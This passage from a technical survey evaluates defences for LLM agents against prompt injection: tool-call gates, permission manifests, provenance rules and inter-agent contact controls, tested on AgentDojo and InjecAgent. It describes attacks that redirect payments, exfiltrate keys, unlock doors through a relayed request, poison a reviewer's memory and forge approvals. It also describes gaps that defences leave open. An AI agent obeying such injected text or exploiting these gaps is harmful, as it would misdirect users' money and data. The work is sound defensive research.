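Neither accuracy test covered these specific limits. Bühler and colleagues sent maintainers only the general capabilities, and the 816 entries in their own comparison were also general. The accuracy of the automatically collected addresses and variable names remains unmeasured, as does whether users approve narrow directories or click through without checking. The approach also works only for resources that the engine can divide, which in AgentBound are files, environment variables and network addresses. AgentBound's current design gives a server either full access to a camera or microphone or none.

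Even the narrowest manifest of this kind would not protect the company from the emailed payment request, because P's payment server needs the same bank address and key to pay a stranger as it does to make a legitimate payment. The manifest vocabulary has no term for a recipient or an amount, so somebody still has to write those limits into a grant and add a check on the tool's arguments before it runs.

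## Controlled experiments on requests to tools

Researchers have written limits of this kind for simulated offices and banks, planted hostile text where an agent would read it, and counted how often the attacker succeeded. Gates do well in these experiments, but how well depends heavily on who wrote the policy and how the researchers defined a successful attack.

### How the benchmarks work

Most of the experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces with working tools: an office with mail, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task from the same workplace. It puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have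 written it and where the agent will read it while doing the user's task. The bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 attacked cases. The first version of the benchmark had 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases in all, and a later version has 949 attacked cases.

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated workplace to see whether the bill is paid and whether money has gone to the attacker. No language model judges the outcome, because injected text might mislead the judge too. The benchmark reports three numbers:

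- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

An attack can also fail because the model is too weak to carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore runs the injection tasks by themselves, as if the user had asked for them. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models were less able to carry out the attacks.

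*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler test that combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. In 30 of the instructions, the attacker asks for something directly harmful, such as a money transfer. In the other 32, the attacker asks the agent to fetch private data and send it away, and the attack succeeds only if the agent does both. Each case begins after the agent has called the right tool for the user. The agent receives a prepared reply from that tool containing the attacker's instruction, and the test records which tool the agent requests next.

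Because pairing produces many cases from few components, the large totals provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would. For example, a gate that never permits the tool one InjecAgent instruction needs passes all 17 cases with that instruction.

### AgentCap's results

AgentCap issues a short-lived token for each tool call that meets its policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it on AgentDojo's 97 attack-free tasks and 949 attacked cases, and on all 1,054 attacked cases from InjecAgent. InjecAgent has no attack-free cases, so they built 51 from its 17 user requests. They ran each benchmark once per model with AgentCap and once without it.

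| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with the gate | User task completed under attack, without and with the gate | Loss on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

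On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 433 to about 48, a change far too large to be explained by variation between single runs. The losses on clean tasks are less certain because they amount to only 3 and 7 tasks out of 97 on AgentDojo, and 6 and 3 out of 51 on InjecAgent, and another run could easily change such small counts.

Without the gate, GPT-4o's two AgentDojo percentages add up to more than 100. In at least

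45.63 + 73.61 − 100 = 19.24 percent

of the attacked cases, the agent therefore completed the user's task and also achieved the attacker's goal. (The count of completed tasks evidently ignores harmful side effects.) A user who only checked whether the job was finished would have noticed nothing wrong.

#### The attacks that remained

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sort GPT-4o's remaining failures into three kinds, without giving a count for each:

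- The attacker wanted the agent to write something, not to call a tool. In the invoice company, this could be a summary that falsely tells the user a supplier's bank details have changed. No tool call takes place, so the gate has nothing to refuse.
- The attacker chose the value of an argument that the policy did not protect. For example, a policy might protect a payment's recipient but not its amount.
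- The policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

A better policy would stop the attacks on arguments and fields. The misleading text requires a different defence, such as having the user check the details with the supplier.

GPT-4o's failures prove that the policies had gaps. GPT-5.4 worked under the same policies, so it must have avoided the gaps by requesting different calls and by not writing what the attacker wanted. Its zeros therefore depend on both the gate and the model, and an operator who switched to another model or faced a more persuasive attacker could not count on the same result.

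#### Policies written with the tasks in view

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote one policy for each AgentDojo workplace before the runs and did not change it once the runs began. The rules did not look for particular attack texts.

But they wrote the policies from the tool schemas and descriptions of the user tasks, so they knew which jobs the agent would have to do. A real operator knows only roughly what people will ask for. Unexpected jobs are the most likely to need a purpose or a combination of tools that the policy omits. The losses on clean tasks are therefore probably smaller than an operator would see with new tasks.

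For InjecAgent, Ji and colleagues also used the benchmark's mapping from each user request to its legitimate tool. This is close to knowing the minimal set of actions for a task, which they acknowledged is often unavailable in advance.

The task descriptions may also have improved the attack figures, because a policy fitted to known tasks can be narrower than one for general use, and narrower policies stop more attacks. A fairer test would be to write the policy from half of the tasks and run the agent on the other half.

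#### Small scenarios, including delegation

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran five scripted scenarios to test separate parts of AgentCap. In one, the gate issued only the four of eight available capabilities that a job needed. In another, it blocked three malicious calls that all succeeded when the agent had standing permissions instead. A gate that limited only the lifetime of permissions and the number of calls let eight calls through before the budget ran out. In a scenario on forbidden combinations, AgentCap refused both attempts.

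Two scenarios on delegation contained nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in an unrelated session, and AgentCap refused all nine. This is useful evidence that the program follows its own rules for tokens. But none of the attempts, as described, resembles agent O's request for 450 euros, which got past the payment service's gate because agent P used its own authority.

The experiments also covered 23 settings of the trust score. In every trial, AgentCap allowed the one legitimate request and cut the agent off after one to ten anomalies. Some trials started with a score of 0.6 or 0.7, below the 0.8 that the sample grant for payments requires, so the legitimate request was presumably for something less sensitive than a payment. The trials don't show how often the score would block legitimate payments.

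### Progent: a model writes the policy

A person had to write AgentCap's policies. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools and argument values. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list.

A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two policies. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one also allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, somebody has to approve it. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and an email causes the policy-writing model to add payments. The solver detects that the new policy allows calls the old one refused, so somebody has to approve it before it takes effect.

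With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In these runs, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore never prevented an expansion, and the low rates depended on the policies the model wrote.

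When the initial policy stayed in place for the whole run, 2.5 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a human reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, none succeeded. But the reviewer was assumed to have strong security awareness and to reject any malicious address, so this result doesn't measure how ordinary users behave. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few decisions to make.

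#### Comparing the two

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent's released code on the same 949 attacked cases as AgentCap. They report that Progent let more attacks through with both models and also completed fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| System | Clean tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | 78.35% | 74.88% |
| Progent | 68.04% | 59.64% |

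They attribute the difference to Progent's practice of restricting arguments to values that the model could anticipate from the user's request. For instance, if the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file, a model that has not seen the file must either guess the recipient or leave that argument unrestricted.

Shi and colleagues, however, found that Progent maintained utility on AgentDojo. Their attack figures are also not directly comparable with those of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, who restored two travel tasks that Shi and colleagues had excluded. In these tasks, the attacker steers the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. Excluding them removes 40 attacked cases, because each is paired with the 20 user tasks in that workplace. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply falsify it, and that even a human would be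 fooled. This is a fair reason to treat these cases separately.

Each team tested its own system favourably, and the comparison is also between a person who had read all the task descriptions and a model given one request at a time. The comparison is good evidence that a carefully prepared policy can permit more useful work, but it doesn't establish that operators should prefer AgentCap, because nobody counted the hours spent preparing its policies.

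### What refusals cost

A gate affects every task, including the great majority that nobody attacks. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's experiment, GPT-4o completed 79 of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks without a gate, 76 with AgentCap and 66 with Progent.

Other designs cause a similar drop in task completion. CaMeL derives the agent's plan from the user's request before untrusted data can influence it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which an agent using CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

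How often a check blocks legitimate work also depends on how varied that work is. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays 20 attacked and 20 benign tasks adapted from AgentDojo, with the agent's proposed call fixed in advance. A CaMeL-style check blocked all 20 attacks but let only 75 percent of the benign tasks succeed. A Progent-style check missed one attack but let every benign task succeed, because its list of permitted internet domains happened to match the few that the tasks needed. A company with thousands of correspondents could not write a list that matched its needs so closely.

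Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, then 100,000 tasks include 100 attacks. At the rates AgentCap reports for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the gate would prevent about 41 successful attacks and cause about 3,100 ordinary tasks to fail, or about 76 failed tasks for each attack prevented. At five minutes each, finishing those 76 by hand would take a little over six hours. Most companies would accept this to prevent a large payment to a stranger, but few would accept it to prevent an unwanted calendar entry. It therefore makes sense to apply the strictest checks to tools whose misuse would do the most harm.

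An agent can still complete a task after a refusal, because AgentCap and Progent both tell it the reason and it can then try something permitted. A refusal can even help the user's task by keeping the agent from pursuing the attacker's goal. This may be why GPT-4o did slightly better with AgentCap on the attacked AgentDojo cases, although a difference of 1.27 points in a single run could also be chance.

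### AgentBound against malicious servers

In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the tools are not malicious. Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound against MCP servers that were malicious or had security flaws. AgentBound restricts each server to the files, addresses and secrets that its manifest and the user permit.

The first experiment used a server written to steal a secret login key from the user's computer. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. With network access blocked, it could still read the key but not send it. With file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

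They then used 14 servers from two public collections. Their results, sorted by the kind of attack, were as follows.

| Kind of attack | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or faulty code in the server | 4 | 2 |
| Hostile instructions in a tool's description | 2 | 0 |
| A tool description that changes after approval | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 2 |
| A description on one server that misdirects another server's tool | 0 | 1 |

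The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only those that needed forbidden resources. Bühler and colleagues count nine attacks as preventable, apparently including this one.

Every attack that AgentBound stopped required access that the server's manifest did not declare. A map server and a weather server tried to contact addresses that were not on their lists. Other attacks needed files or system commands that the servers had not been granted. The attacker's method of persuading the model did not affect the result, because the engine checked only what the server tried to reach.

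The attacks that succeeded stayed within the servers' declared permissions. One exploited a flaw in how a chat server handled database queries. The server was allowed to query its database, and AgentBound cannot distinguish a malicious query from a legitimate one. In another case, the description of a tool for telling the time led the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The wallet's server contacted its usual address and used its usual permission, but with a different recipient. Checking the recipient against a list of approved accounts would have blocked the transfer. Two prompt injections affected only the model and needed no forbidden resource, so there was nothing for AgentBound to block.

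This collection of servers is too small to show what share of real attacks AgentBound would stop. The people who wrote the manifests were also unusually well informed. Bühler and colleagues wrote the manifests for ten of the servers by hand during testing, and checked the automatically generated ones for the other four. One tester approved the specific permissions, probably with more care than most users would take. Bühler and colleagues also did not report how many ordinary tasks an agent could complete with AgentBound running, so its loss of utility can't be compared with AgentCap's.

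### ScopeGate's tests, and what "attack success" means

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate, the five-stage check of a tool's name and arguments, on 48 prepared requests that its policy should refuse, such as disguised spellings of approved names and amounts that are not ordinary numbers. ScopeGate refused all 48.

Mellafe Zuvic then let the language model GLM-5.2 attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds. After each refusal, the model received the gate's reason and could try something else. It made 29 unauthorized requests, and the gate refused all of them. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless requests that the gate correctly allowed.

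None of the 29 attempts succeeded, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Even if the attempts were independent, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 percent. The attacker also could not change the policy, so it could only look for mistakes in the gate's code. A request that the policy wrongly permitted would not have counted as a bypass.

The test for excessive refusals is even smaller. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests from two models, but ten trials are too few to rule out that it refuses as many as one legitimate request in four.

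In a simulated payment service, three models each tried to make an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every one. Mellafe Zuvic still counts these as successful attacks on the model, defining "attack success" as the model attempting the action. AgentCap's figures include only actions that the tool carried out. If a gate refused every request, the attack success rate could still be 100 percent under Mellafe Zuvic's definition, while the rate for attacks through tools would be zero under AgentCap's.

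This definition also applies to Mellafe Zuvic's survey of 27 models. The attack presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.9 percent for 15 leading models. These rates indicate how often a gate would need to block a request, not how often it would fail to do so.

Other experiments have faced the same ambiguity. One of AgentDojo's Slack checks counts an attack as successful if the attacker's call appears in the record of the run, even if a gate blocked it, so Shi and colleagues corrected those results by hand. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports attack success both as AgentDojo scores it and with an attack counted as unsuccessful if the policy denied all its identifiable tool calls. It also runs each configuration five times, which more of these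 studies should do.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the figures so far come from attacks that existed before the defence did. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a designer can easily build a weak defence that stops any particular fixed attack. Narisetty and colleagues describe tests of twelve earlier defences, which tried to detect hostile text or train models to ignore it. Most of the twelve had reported attack success near zero. Researchers then designed new attacks for each defence, and against most of them the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

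Gates should resist attacks better than models do, because an attack's wording doesn't affect a check that compares a payment's recipient with a fixed list. Models are much more sensitive to wording. In InjecAgent, adding a standard phrase to the attacker's instruction raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 24 to 47 percent. An attacker who knows the gate's list has to find a harmful request that it permits.

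Progent is more exposed because its policy-writing model reads some of the same untrusted text as the agent. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on this model, again with every expansion approved, and attack success rose only slightly.

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe Research, who did not develop Progent, repeated the experiment on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack they wrote specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. This is a valuable outside check, but the lower figure doesn't mean that knowing the defence is useless to an attacker, because a small model may have trouble following a more elaborate instruction and they tested only one handwritten template. They leave stronger, automatically optimized attacks for later work.

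*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports a harder test of its own system, IntentFlow, in which an attacker with full knowledge of the design made 42 attacks. Four succeeded, all by placing an attacker's address or instruction inside free text, such as the body of a message, where the gate did not treat it as a protected value. The developers had strengthened the system with these kinds of attack in mind, so they expect a separate set of attacks to be a fairer test.

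*APEX* (2026) uses a more systematic method. A model rewrites the attack separately for each defence, using feedback from that defence. The researchers then keep the final version unchanged and use it only against that defence. If more groups used this method, comparisons between gates would be more informative, since a system would no longer look strong just because it happened to handle the standard attack well.

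Tests with better attacks would also need a better selection of tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) divides 609 AgentDojo attack pairs into 524 that cross from one tool to another and 85 that stay within a single tool. A gate could stop many of the 524 by permitting only the tools that the user's task requires. Stopping the other 85 requires checking the arguments. A gate could achieve a low overall attack success rate on AgentDojo while doing badly on requests like the emailed payment, where the user's task requires the payment tool and the attacker changes only the recipient. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal this weakness.

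### Who writes the policy

AgentCap, AgentBound and ScopeGate all enforced their policies correctly, apart from a bug in an early version of ScopeGate that Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed. The remaining failures came mainly from attacks that the policy permitted or that didn't involve a controlled resource. This is strong evidence that a program outside the model can enforce a given policy, at least at this scale.

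There is much less evidence that operators will write such policies. In these experiments, the policy writers were either security researchers who knew the tools and had time to think about attacks, or language models working on a benchmark. Even the researchers made mistakes. AgentCap includes a program that analyses a policy before use. It showed that nobody could ever get permission to delete a customer under Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's customer-service policy, because one rule required a capability that another excluded. They had to correct a similar mistake in their banking policy. The program can find contradictions between rules, but it cannot detect that a policy writer forgot to protect a payment's recipient.

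*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern about Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are hard to write by hand without errors. Having a model write them saves labour, but the comparison with AgentCap suggests that this can lose useful work. *NOMOS* (2026) instead translates a company's existing written policies into checks on tool calls. This could spare the operator from learning a policy language, but the checks would still omit any rule the company never wrote down.

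Researchers could measure the problem directly by giving the people who run a company's software a description of its tools and a day to write the grants, then testing those grants with tasks and attacks that the people who wrote them had not seen. The results would include the mistakes, shortcuts and overly broad permissions of ordinary work. For the invoice company, the experiment would show whether the person responsible thought to restrict the recipient's bank account or only the name on the invoice.

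## Controlled experiments on requests between agents

A gate in front of a payment tool can compare two values, the recipient and the amount, with a list. But when one agent asks another for a payment, the request may be a paragraph of ordinary prose. There are fewer experiments on such requests than on tool calls, and most of these experiments are small.

### What changes when an agent receives the request

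Suppose O writes to P, "Please settle what we owe A for last week." A gate that reads this message can confirm the sender and perhaps the supplier's name. It can't check the amount, because P hasn't worked it out yet. Even if O states an amount, P's model still determines what P does with it, and P might pay twice or pay somebody else whose name appears in a quoted email.

The operator can reduce this problem by making O fill in fields for the supplier and the amount, since A2A messages can carry structured data. The gate can then check these fields as it would check a tool's arguments. But this works only if P acts on the fields alone. If P's model also reads a covering note, P may act on something in the note that the gate hasn't checked.

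P also has its own authority and can choose any action that its credential permits, while a currency converter can only convert currencies. Letting a message through the gate to P therefore makes a wider range of actions possible than letting through a call to a simple tool.

A harmful request can also consist entirely of permitted messages. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated home using AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to each other. The user has installed a third-party web search agent that has no permission to unlock doors. A smart lock agent in the same system does have that permission, and it unlocks the front door when the search agent sends a request. Both agents stay within their permissions, since the search agent may send messages and the lock agent may open the lock, and no message is forged. The attack also worked on two other agent frameworks.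 The search agent need not be malicious, because a hostile web page can cause a benign one to send the same message. To refuse the request, a gate at the lock would need information about where it came from.

AgentCap's delegation scenarios don't test this case, because all the attempts there misused tokens.

### A reviewer that approves everything

One response is to let agents persuade each other of anything and check only the final action. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using four components. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task along. A Researcher retrieves information, a Validator decides whether the task is acceptable, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator use the same version of Gemma 4. The team wrote 60 tasks,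 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition.

Before acting, the Executor requires a signed, single-use token that names the task. It also checks a separate policy to determine whether the action is permissible, regardless of what the Validator decided.

In the first attack, memory poisoning, the attacker corrupts the agents' shared memory. The researchers simulated this by replacing the Validator with a routine that approves every task without calling the model. With the Executor's checks switched off, every unsafe task ran. With both checks on, all the safe tasks still ran and none of the unsafe ones did, even though the Validator remained compromised in every trial.

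These extreme results follow from the setup. If the reviewer approves everything and the Executor checks nothing, every task must run. Safin and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer's 100 percent failure rate is also built in. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker could corrupt a real reviewer, but it does confirm that the Executor's protection works without an honest reviewer.

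Measuring the two failures separately was also useful, because a company that counted only harmful actions would find none and might not notice that its reviewer had stopped reviewing.

#### When the attacker has the signing key

The attacker in these trials also held the key that signs the tokens. To find out which check stopped the attack, the researchers ran the 60 tasks with each combination of checks, using one seed.

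| Checks at the Executor | Unsafe tasks that ran |
|---|---|
| None | All |
| Signed token only | All |
| Policy only | None |
| Both | None |

An attacker with the key can sign any approval, and the token check will accept it. A valid signature proves only that someone with the key approved the task, not that the task is allowed.

Tokens may still help against an attacker without the key, who couldn't forge an approval, reuse an old one or move one to another task. The researchers leave this case for later work. The invoice company should keep the signing key away from the agents and have the payment gate check the recipient and amount even when the approval is genuine. The policy needs the same protection as the key, since an attacker who could edit the policy wouldn't need to forge an approval.

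#### The policy and the answer key

In the main runs, the policy contained the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. The Executor refused any task labeled "unsafe", and the scoring counted the refusal as a success, so a working program could not have produced any other result. The zero therefore shows that the Executor followed its policy, but not that anyone could have written such a policy without already knowing the labels.

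Safin and colleagues recognised this problem and wrote a second policy by hand. It lists which actions may use which resources and has no access to the labels. Its decisions matched the labels on all 60 tasks, and again no unsafe task ran. This removes the circularity from the program, although the same group wrote both the tasks and the policy.

The perfect agreement also means that the test was fairly easy. A policy that considers only the action and the resource gives the same answer whenever both are the same. Since the policy was right on all 60 tasks, they can't include a pair like the genuine and forged invoices from supplier A, where the same payment is right for one and wrong for the other. A check on the final action is most likely to miss requests like these.

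#### A forged approval that stops honest work

The second attack leaves the Validator's model in place. The Researcher retrieves a document containing a false claim that somebody has already approved the task, and the Validator reads a summary that includes this claim.

No unsafe task ran, even without the Executor's checks, because the Validator approved none of them. But the Validator also refused 59.3 percent of safe tasks with the checks off and 49.1 percent with them on. The checks can't have caused the lower refusal rate, because they apply only after the Validator has approved a task. The Validator's decisions varied a great deal between runs, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 49.1 percent figure is 28 to 70 percent.

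The attacker therefore failed to cause a harmful action but stopped about half of the legitimate work. If the invoice company used a similar reviewer, somebody could hold up its payments by sending emails with clumsy claims of approval. A gate at the payment service couldn't help, because the legitimate requests would never reach it.

The researchers then added a component called the Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. It makes one extra call to the same model to find claims that somebody has already reviewed or approved the task, then removes them and leaves the other details in place. It cannot approve or block anything. Refusals of safe tasks fell from 49.1 to 7.4 percent, or from about 53 to 8 of the 108 trials. Safin and colleagues don't report how many safe tasks the Validator refuses when there is no attack, so some of the remaining eight refusals may not have been caused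 by the forged claims.

However, with the Observer in place, the Validator approved unsafe tasks in three of 72 trials (4.2 percent), having approved none before. The researchers suggest that the obvious forgery had made the Validator more likely to reject any task, and that without it the Validator had to judge each task on its merits and sometimes made mistakes. The Executor's policy stopped all three tasks. An operator who installed the Observer without that policy would have recovered a lot of legitimate work but allowed a few harmful actions.

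The Observer removed the forged claim in 97.2 percent of the attacked trials, and in a separate test it removed nothing from 60 clean cases. These results are good, but the forged claims were easy to spot, and the researchers warn that an attacker who adapted to the Observer could write more plausible ones. The experiment also used only one model, and another might accept forged claims more often.

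### SEAgent: rules about the path of a request

A check on the final action can't distinguish a payment the user wanted from an identical one that a stranger suggested. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to take the origin of a request into account. While the agents work, it maintains a graph of how information has moved between them. Each user, agent, tool and database is a point in the graph, and each message, tool call or reply adds an arrow. For the emailed payment, the relevant path is

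mailbox → R → O → P → payment service.

Somebody first has to label the points. The labels come from a short list.

| What the label describes | Applies to | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the operation | Tools | Local, external, physical |
| Type of operation | Tools | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high |
| Privacy | Tools, databases | General, personal |
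| Integrity | Tools, agents, databases | Trusted, unfiltered |

A rule consists of a path, conditions on the labels along it, and an outcome (allow the call, deny it or ask the user). One rule in the experiments denies any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool of moderate or high sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. This rule keeps the front door locked because the path starts at the third-party search agent.

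Another rule covers trusted agents that have read hostile content. It applies to paths from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a sensitive tool that writes or executes. If the company labels its mailbox as such a source, the rule stops the payment requested by email, even though R, O and P are all trusted. P can still make payments in other circumstances, which it could not do if the gate limited every request to the permissions that all the agents share.

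Genuine invoices take the same path. SEAgent's rules can also test arguments, so the operator could add a more specific rule that allows this path when the recipient matches an approved supplier, but someone would still have to maintain the supplier list.

#### How SEAgent treats gaps and old information

SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the call. A forgotten rule or a wrong label can therefore let a harmful call through without an error message. Allowing unmatched calls makes SEAgent easier to install in an existing system, but for payments the operator should add a rule that denies any call that no other rule allows.

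Asking the user has a similar weakness. A user can allow a call once or always allow the pattern, and always allowing it creates a permanent exception for that path. If someone in finance chooses "always allow" while approving a genuine invoice, the exception would presumably also cover the next emailed payment, even to a different recipient, because Ji and colleagues describe the exception as consisting of the path alone.

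After each user request, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' working memory. Otherwise one web search could block sensitive actions for the rest of the day. If a later request needs earlier information, a model selects the relevant entries and SEAgent restores their arrows, so the information keeps its history.

#### Attack results

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, SEAgent cut the attack success rate from 39.14 percent without a defence to zero. It also cut the rate to zero on InjecAgent, from between 7 and 46 percent depending on the kind of harm. In an added test with hostile text in a database, the rate fell from between 50 and 80 percent to zero.

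These results are for single agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for requests between agents and present the smart lock attack as a case study. SEAgent blocked it, which illustrates the path rule well, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often the rule would work.

The results also depend on the assumptions that the tools come from a trusted developer, that agents exceed their task only when hostile input leads them to, and that the labels are correct. For the experiments, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected its mistakes. A company that installs new agents every week would have to keep doing this, because the labels don't update automatically when an agent or a tool changes.

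#### Effects on ordinary work

The researchers measured wrongful refusals on API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues propose labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would let both tasks through, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also cover hostile edits. An exception limited to booking appointments would leave fewer actions open to such edits.

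This low rate may not carry over to the invoice company. The main results do not include a completion rate for AgentDojo's legitimate tasks. Many of those tasks require an agent to read something and then act on it, and path rules are most likely to block tasks of this kind.

The memory component had mixed effects. In a version of API-Bank that used it, the share of correct tool calls rose from 76 to 78 percent for tasks with one tool and from 67 to 78 percent for those with three or more. For tasks with two tools it fell from 74 to 50 percent.

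A separate test of ordinary work between agents used travel and mortgage tasks, with nine agents in one scenario and five in the other. Agents with SEAgent completed 74.2 percent of the travel goals and 63.1 percent of the mortgage goals, compared with 72.0 and 52.5 percent for agents without it. But the tools were simulated, and the researchers ran SEAgent without labels or rules, so it had nothing to refuse. The differences therefore reflect its memory component and chance. Nobody has measured how much legitimate cooperation between agents the path rules would block.

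### Checking the response as well

A gate in front of P protects P from bad requests, but the agent that makes a request also takes a risk, because it reads the answer. Suppose O asks an agent run by supplier A whether an order has shipped. Any gate should allow this harmless question. If an attacker has taken over A's agent, the danger is in the reply, and no check on O's question can detect it.

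O's side therefore needs a gate for incoming replies, which should ask:

- Did A's agent sign the reply, and did it address the reply to O?
- Is the reply recent?
- Does it answer a question that O still has open?
- Has O already accepted the same reply?
- Does it contain only the fields that O asked for?

Each of these questions can catch something the others miss. A correctly signed and recent reply may concern another customer's order. A reply that was true last week may be out of date. A reply about the right order may include an extra field with a new bank account. The gate has to examine fields at every level, because a check that inspects only simple values would miss an account number inside a list.

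A reply can pass all of these checks and still be false. For example, A's agent can report a shipment that never left. A field that O asked for can also contain hostile text, so the gate should label the reply as untrusted and check whatever O requests next, as it would after O read an email.

### SAGA: which agents may contact each other

An operator can also prevent some harmful messages by blocking contact between two agents. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for doing this with agents that belong to different people, such as the calendar agents of two colleagues. The system relies on a central service called the Provider, which keeps the registry of users and agents and enforces the contact policy that each user writes for an agent, as summarised in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026).

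The policy lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each may have. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. In one example, any agent from a company may have 25 keys, but its calendar agents may have only 10 each, except for Alice's, which may have 15.

If the invoice company used SAGA, O would contact P as follows:

1. O asks the Provider for permission to contact P.
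2. The Provider consults P's policy, deducts one key from O's allowance, and sends O the key and P's address.
3. O and P use this key and O's own long-term key to compute a secret that only they share. P then creates an access token, encrypted with the secret, which contains O's public key, an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. O attaches the token to each request, and P checks that it belongs to O, has not expired and has requests left.

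The Provider is not involved in the conversation until the token runs out. If O has *k* keys and each token permits *q* requests, O can send at most *kq* requests before P's owner has to extend the allowance. With ten keys and ten requests per token, the limit is 100. A larger *q* means less frequent contact with the Provider, but it also lets an attacker who has taken over O send more requests before the next check.

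P's owner can remove O from the policy at any time, and the Provider then issues no more keys. Syros and colleagues write that removal also makes existing tokens unusable, but the checks they list for each request don't include the contact policy, so P's owner would be wise to have P discard O's token as well.

#### What the tests covered

The researchers tried eight kinds of attack. SAGA blocked seven, including contact without a token, use of another agent's token, impersonation and an agent's attempt to register copies of itself. In the eighth, the malicious agent had a valid token, so SAGA accepted its requests until the token expired or reached its limit.

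In the slides for their talk at the security conference NDSS, Syros and colleagues (2026) count all eight as mitigated and list protection against prompt injection among the things SAGA does not attempt. That boundary is reasonable for a system that controls contact, but the emailed payment belongs to the eighth kind, since P's owner wants O to be able to reach P. The design ties each token to a task, but the token's listed contents don't include a description of the task, so P can't use the token to tell whether a payment belongs to the user's request.

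The slides also report a formal verification, using two automated tools, that registration and communication are authentic and messages stay secret even if an attacker can intercept messages and create new ones. The design assumes that the Provider follows the protocol but may try to learn from the data it handles. The 2026 follow-up on Byzantine adversaries considers participants that may depart from the protocol in any way.

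SAGA adds little delay. In tests with agents and the Provider on three continents, it added 0.165 seconds each to scheduling a meeting, submitting an expense report and writing a blog post. Without SAGA, these tasks took between 28 seconds and six minutes, mostly spent waiting for the language models, so SAGA added less than 0.6 percent to each. All the agents finished their tasks. The final version handled between 100,000 and 200,000 requests a minute for the main operations, and Syros and colleagues estimate that it can support about 270 million agents when seven groups of servers share the database.

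### Fixed rules and models that read messages

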